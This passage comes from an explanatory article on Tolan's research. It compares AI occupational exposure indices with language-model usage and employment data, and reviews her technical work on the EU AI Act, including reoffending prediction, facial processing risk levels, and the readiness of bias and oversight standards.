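A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Even the highest correlation here means the two rankings share only about a fifth of their variation. The four indices rank cleaners, waiters, care workers and electrotechnology engineers similarly, but they disagree about many jobs in between. Felten's index ranks drivers much higher, perhaps because its benchmarks focused on perception. Converting American occupational codes to international ones may also have lowered the agreement.

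Because the indices agree so little, a government using one to choose whom to retrain would pick different workers depending on the index. The low agreement does not prove any of them wrong, since a task can suit machine learning without attracting patents. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of employers that adopt AI, used all three rival measures together for a similar reason, treating them as complementary.

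### Research effort as a guide to progress

The team measured research activity because performance scores for different tasks, such as playing a video game and translating text, have no common scale. Progress also often comes in jumps that a straight trend line misses. But research effort can lead nowhere, and the team acknowledges that breakthroughs do not always come where most people are working.

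Counting documents also creates problems. Go accounts for 17% of average activity, about 230 times as much as SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. DRIVE, a small collection of retinal images, scores well above ImageNet, the photograph collection that helped make deep learning famous. "Go" and "drive" are common English words, so the counts probably include documents unrelated to the benchmarks. As a check, Tolan and her co-authors compared their activity figures with Google searches. The correlation was 0.43, or 0.68 after they excluded benchmarks with no recorded search interest.

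An ability that no benchmark tests also adds nothing to an occupation's exposure, even if AI systems have that ability. In the 2020 working paper, none of the 328 benchmarks required metacognition. Trends in research activity can mislead too. The share devoted to comprehension and expression declined slightly in the decade to 2018, just before language models greatly improved what AI could do with text.

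### What language models changed

The published scores use research intensities from 2018. The authors did not expect AI to affect, in the near future, abilities that deal with people, but they noted that large language models might change communication and comprehension. Data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, allow a rough test. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) uses these data to rank 756 occupations, and its top five appear below beside the closest groups in the 2021 index. The two columns use different scales, so only the relative positions are comparable.

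| Occupation in the usage data | Usage score | Closest group in the 2021 index | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.745 | Software developers and analysts | 0.983 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.701 | Client information workers | 0.412 |
| Data entry keyers | 0.671 | Keyboard operators | 0.840 |
| Medical records specialists | 0.667 | Other health associate professionals | 0.487 |
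| Market research analysts | 0.648 | Sales, marketing and public relations professionals | 0.815 |

The 2021 index matched usage well for programming, data entry and marketing but poorly for customer service. The poor match for medical records is less informative, because that group also includes very different health jobs. Much customer service work is reading and writing, so its high usage score may reflect comprehension more than social understanding. The expectation about people-related abilities therefore seems wrong for communication by text, but these data are not enough to judge it for care or leadership.

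Usage data also have gaps, since they cover only one company's products. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, explain that Anthropic's measure also gives a task a score of zero unless it was feasible for AI according to an earlier set of ratings. Only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had a positive score.

### Newer measures

Those earlier ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked in 2023 whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. People and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, both rated the tasks. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the result as the most widely cited estimate, with 80% of American workers having at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% having at least half. They also report that when Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise with three newer models, average exposure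 differed by a factor of 3.6. The models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate 18,796 tasks and found that the results depend heavily on how researchers weight tasks for which AI would need extra software or image understanding. A task counts as 1 if a general AI system alone can halve the time it takes, and 0 if AI cannot do so even with those additions. Tasks in between get a weight that the researcher must choose. If a job spends 40% of its time on tasks that count as 1 and 40% on tasks that need extra software, its exposure is 0.4 with a weight of zero, 0.6 with a half, and 0.8 with one. Eloundou and colleagues used a half. At that weight, the index by Mouchel and colleagues, once adjusted to match observed usage, counts fewer exposed workers than theirs, but at zero it counts more.

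Recent indices often rank occupations more similarly than the early ones did. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.853 between a language-model measure and a later version of Felten's index. It also finds that more exposed jobs tend to be less dull, dirty and dangerous, which is consistent with the low position of cleaners in the 2021 index. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds correlations for British occupations of 0.75 to 0.80 with the indices of Felten and Eloundou, but only 0.31 with Webb's. Rank correlations ignore the overall level of exposure, so models can rank occupations similarly and still give very different estimates of how much work is exposed.

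The ranking in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), however, correlates negatively with older indices, including Felten's, though it is close to Eloundou's. The index starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy.

Estimates of what AI could do also differ from observations of what people use it for. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that 93% of occupations include at least one exposed task, while 64% include one that AI actually carries out. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), new ratings correlate 0.60 with observed usage across all matched occupations, but only 0.48 among cognitive ones. Other researchers now measure delegation to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares job tasks with the instruction files that people publish for such agents,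 and *The Delegation Divide* (2026) directly rates how fully people could delegate each task.

Most of these measures are based on tasks, but researchers have also continued to work with abilities. Hernández-Orallo helped develop ADeLe, a set of scales introduced in 2025 for rating how demanding a test question is. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes how ADeLe rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each of 18 scales. The 2021 index recorded only whether a benchmark needed an ability, while ADeLe also records how much of it is needed. Researchers can compare these levels with a model's actual successes and failures.

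*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar idea to jobs. It uses expert ratings of how important each core capability is for an activity and describes AI systems in terms of the same capabilities. Like the 2021 index, it links work to AI through capabilities, but it uses evidence of AI performance instead of research effort.

### Whether exposure predicts changes in employment

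Tests of exposure indices against employment data give mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, published before ChatGPT came out, Georgieff and Hyee (2022) adapted Felten's index to 23 OECD countries and found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth.

Lund and colleagues describe two later American studies. Dominski and Lee compared the months around the start of 2023 with the same period two years later, using an index that they update as AI improves. A ten-point rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points, but other changes in those years, such as higher interest rates, may also have affected office jobs. Frank and colleagues found that no single index predicted unemployment risk well, while a weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation in that risk between occupations.

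There was very little evidence of firms using AI in 2021, so Tolan and colleagues could not test whether their index predicted changes in employment. They checked their ranking against other rankings instead. Georgieff and Hyee used Felten's index, and Dominski and Lee built their own, so neither study shows whether the 2021 index predicts such changes.

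## Tolan's part in technical work for the EU AI Act

While at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), Tolan also took part in technical work on the EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and permits others, called high-risk, only under strict requirements. Developers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible, for example, but the Act doesn't specify which accuracy measure to use or what score is good enough. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies are writing technical standards that supply this detail. According to the JRC's 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, developers who follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The JRC helps the Commission by analysing existing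 standards and commenting on drafts.

Tolan did not co-write that brief, but her name appears on three earlier publications about the Act or the plans that led to it: the follow-up to the Catalan study, a survey of facial processing, and a review of technical standards.

### Reoffending prediction as a high-risk use

The Catalan follow-up includes a policy discussion based on the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which came before the proposed Act. The White Paper's two criteria for risk were whether an application belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely and whether the particular use is risky. Tolan and her co-authors concluded that reoffending prediction met both. Judicial decisions belong to the public sector, which is among the risky sectors in the White Paper, and a risk assessment can affect a person's legal rights.

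The team thought the gain in accuracy was too large for policymakers to ignore, but wanted human oversight to guard against discrimination. They argued that people can be as biased as a model, but that a model can do more damage because it repeats the same bias in every case, often without anyone noticing. They also wanted someone to check that decisions considered relevant risk factors, even those that correlate only weakly with reoffending.

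This recommendation was a precaution. The study had not tested it, since no professional in the Catalan data saw a model's forecast. The authors called for more research on how people and models decide together.

### Facial processing under the proposed Act

*The landscape of facial processing applications* (Hupont, Tolan and colleagues, 2022) applied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act to systems that analyse or alter images of faces. The team identified 12 technical tasks, from detecting a face to reading lips, and searched for research on them published between 2012 and 2021. Of the 37,194 papers they found, only 211 named a practical application and reported concrete work towards it. They also searched the websites of 183 companies. They kept an application if at least three papers or one company's product supported it, which left 60 applications.

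They then assigned each application a risk level. The proposal regulated uses rather than techniques, so the same software could have different risk levels depending on its use. For instance, a system for recording attendance could become high-risk if a school or employer used it to penalise people for being absent.

| Purpose | Applications | Risk under the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | 20 | Five could be illegal if police used them in real time; six others were high-risk |
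| Sorting people into categories, such as age groups | 7 | Mostly a duty to inform the people affected |
| Recognising emotions | 18 | Usually a duty to inform; nine could be high-risk, for example in hiring, policing or cars |
| Other purposes, such as counting people or making deepfakes | 15 | Mostly minimal; four could be high-risk as parts of medical devices |

Some high-risk uses, such as searching video footage for a particular person, were already well established on the market, but Hupont and colleagues found that the technology still fell short of what the proposal required. The proposal called for error-free data, but even after automated cleaning, up to a tenth of the labels in one collection of 42 million images could be wrong. About 70% of the faces in that collection were white and only 38% were female.

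Common performance measures could also mislead. In one widely used test set, 74% of the images show men, so a program that always answers "man" would be 74% accurate. As in Catalonia, an overall score can hide which group has more errors. The team also found few attempts to make facial processing explainable, and no agreement on how to judge an explanation.

The authors based the risk levels on their own reading of a draft and warned that the law might change. The adopted Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and generally treats other emotion recognition as high-risk, whereas the survey had put most such systems at a lower level. Lawmakers also relaxed the requirement that data be free of errors, adding "to the best extent possible".

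### Reviewing standards for the Act

Tolan was the second of ten authors on *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido et al., 2023), a JRC report on whether existing standards could support the Act. It reviewed eight documents from IEEE, an international engineering association: five standards, some still drafts, and three sets of criteria for certifying AI systems.

Two JRC experts assessed each document independently, using a questionnaire on matters such as its maturity, its level of detail and how easily someone could check compliance. They then met to agree on a score for each requirement that the document addressed. The score runs from 0 to 1 and roughly multiplies breadth by depth. A document could score 0.5 by covering half of a requirement in full detail or all of it in half the detail needed. Other experts compared the three most relevant standards with work by ISO and IEC, the main international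 standards bodies.

| Requirement in the proposed Act | Ethical design (IEEE 7000) | Transparency (IEEE P7001) | Bias (IEEE P7003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Transparency | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

A dash means the experts gave no score because the document covered little of that requirement. The transparency standard scored only 0.22 on transparency because it mainly concerns explaining a system's decisions, while the Act also requires specific information in the instructions for use. Its strength was record-keeping, for which the reviewers had found few other standards written for AI.

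The scores are expert judgements, and Soler Garrido and colleagues advised readers not to rely on them alone. For example, the draft on bias had only moderate scores because bias matters to many of the Act's requirements but has no article of its own. The team still named the draft a priority for European standards.

That draft still contained too little guidance on choosing fairness metrics and thresholds, or on distinguishing justified from unjustified bias. Tolan had concluded in 2018 that such choices depend on the setting, so a more detailed standard could guide them but could not provide one correct answer for every system.

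The reviewers also found little in the three standards about how a person can step in and control a system. They found that the ethical design standard focused on the early stages of development and did not specify whose values to follow, so a company could complete every step without addressing the risks named in the Act. For transparency, the team favoured simple, proven methods such as good documentation, because some techniques for explaining AI decisions may not reflect how the system reached them.

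IEEE (2024) has since completed the bias standard. Following it does not by itself give developers a presumption of compliance with the Act, because it is not a European standard cited in the Official Journal.

### How the adopted law compares with Tolan's findings

The adopted Act also treats AI as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use it to assess someone's risk of offending or reoffending, provided the assessment is not based solely on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person. The authorities include those that carry out criminal sentences, so the rules would probably apply to a model like those in the Catalan study. They would probably not apply to SAVRY, because a checklist that professionals fill in and add up is not normally an AI system. An authority could therefore avoid the Act's requirements by using the checklist, even though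 the 2019 study found that experts using it also wrongly flagged Maghrebis too often.

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The Catalan results suggest that these steps help but are not enough, since altering the training data reduced the disparities without reliably removing them. The instructions for use must also report performance for particular groups where appropriate. The Act sets no limit on how much error rates may differ between groups, although anti-discrimination law still applies.

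The Act bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics, whether a person will commit a crime. Its preamble gives nationality and place of residence as examples of these characteristics, and both were influential features in the Catalan models. However, the ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The young people in Catalonia had served sentences for known crimes, and the models also used their criminal records. If a professional made the final assessment, such a model would therefore probably be high-risk rather than banned.

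This does not answer the follow-up's objection to systems that rely only on facts a young person cannot change. A criminal record is verifiable, but the person cannot change it, and the Act does not require predictions to use anything the person could change.

The law is closer to Tolan's 2018 argument that hiding sensitive attributes does not prevent discrimination. As adopted, the Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they had to delete the sensitive data afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has since extended the legal basis for this kind of processing.

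None of this shows that Tolan's research shaped the Act. On reoffending, the follow-up took its risk criteria from the Commission's own White Paper, so some agreement with the Act was likely.

### When the rules apply and whether the standards are ready

The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling has applied since February 2025, but the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

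| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including reoffending prediction | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The dates for the bans come from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and those for high-risk systems from the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

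The standards are also late. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is writing them. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists a standard on quality management as published and those on risk management, data, bias, logging, transparency and human oversight as drafts. After a standard is published, the Commission must still assess it before citing it.

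The European Commission described its checks of the draft standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the JRC reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also decided that an existing ISO/IEC standard on AI management could not meet the Act's quality management requirement, partly because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. The JRC had explained in its 2024 brief that international standards tend to protect the goals of organisations using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

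The draft European standard on bias may not close the gap that Soler Garrido and colleagues found. Its scope, published in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, covers bias from a model's design as well as from its data. But it includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", as judged by their own specification of the system. If the final text leaves that judgement mainly to them, it will have the same weakness as Tolan's case-by-case approach, because companies could pick whichever criterion suits their product. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, the head of the working group, lists a section on measures of bias with the note "help welcomed".

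### Should standards bodies decide what is fair?

The main criticism of this arrangement is that it leaves political choices to technical committees. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act hands difficult questions about bias to organisations whose expertise is mostly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the questions themselves, but they may never finish if they wait for companies, campaigners and researchers to agree. A standard could also be too vague to help developers or too rigid for the many different uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt admit that criticising the arrangement is easier than finding an alternative within the Act's framework.

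Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman that large companies dominate the committee and that its work is too secret. The organisation wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to make consultants declare their clients.

In its reply, the Commission accepts that it must monitor the work closely and check each standard against the law before citing it. Anyone can comment on drafts during a public consultation, and the European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after it is cited. The Commission refuses to release working documents. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, and that earlier disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On industry influence, it says the work needs industry's technical knowledge. It also cites a 2025 questionnaire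 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

The questionnaire does not fully resolve the complaint, since some independent experts may be consultants with industry clients. The Commission's power to reject a standard is a stronger safeguard, and its decision on the ISO/IEC standard shows it is willing to turn down unsuitable work. But officials can only check a standard against what the Act requires, and the Act sets no threshold for an acceptable difference in error rates.

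If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to cover the delay. With common specifications, a public institution would be responsible for the choice, although elected legislators would still not have made it directly.

It would be better for standards to specify how developers must measure and report error rates, and for legislators to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable in each field. Legislators would also need to help choose which groups developers compare, since a category as broad as "foreigners" can hide disparities within it.
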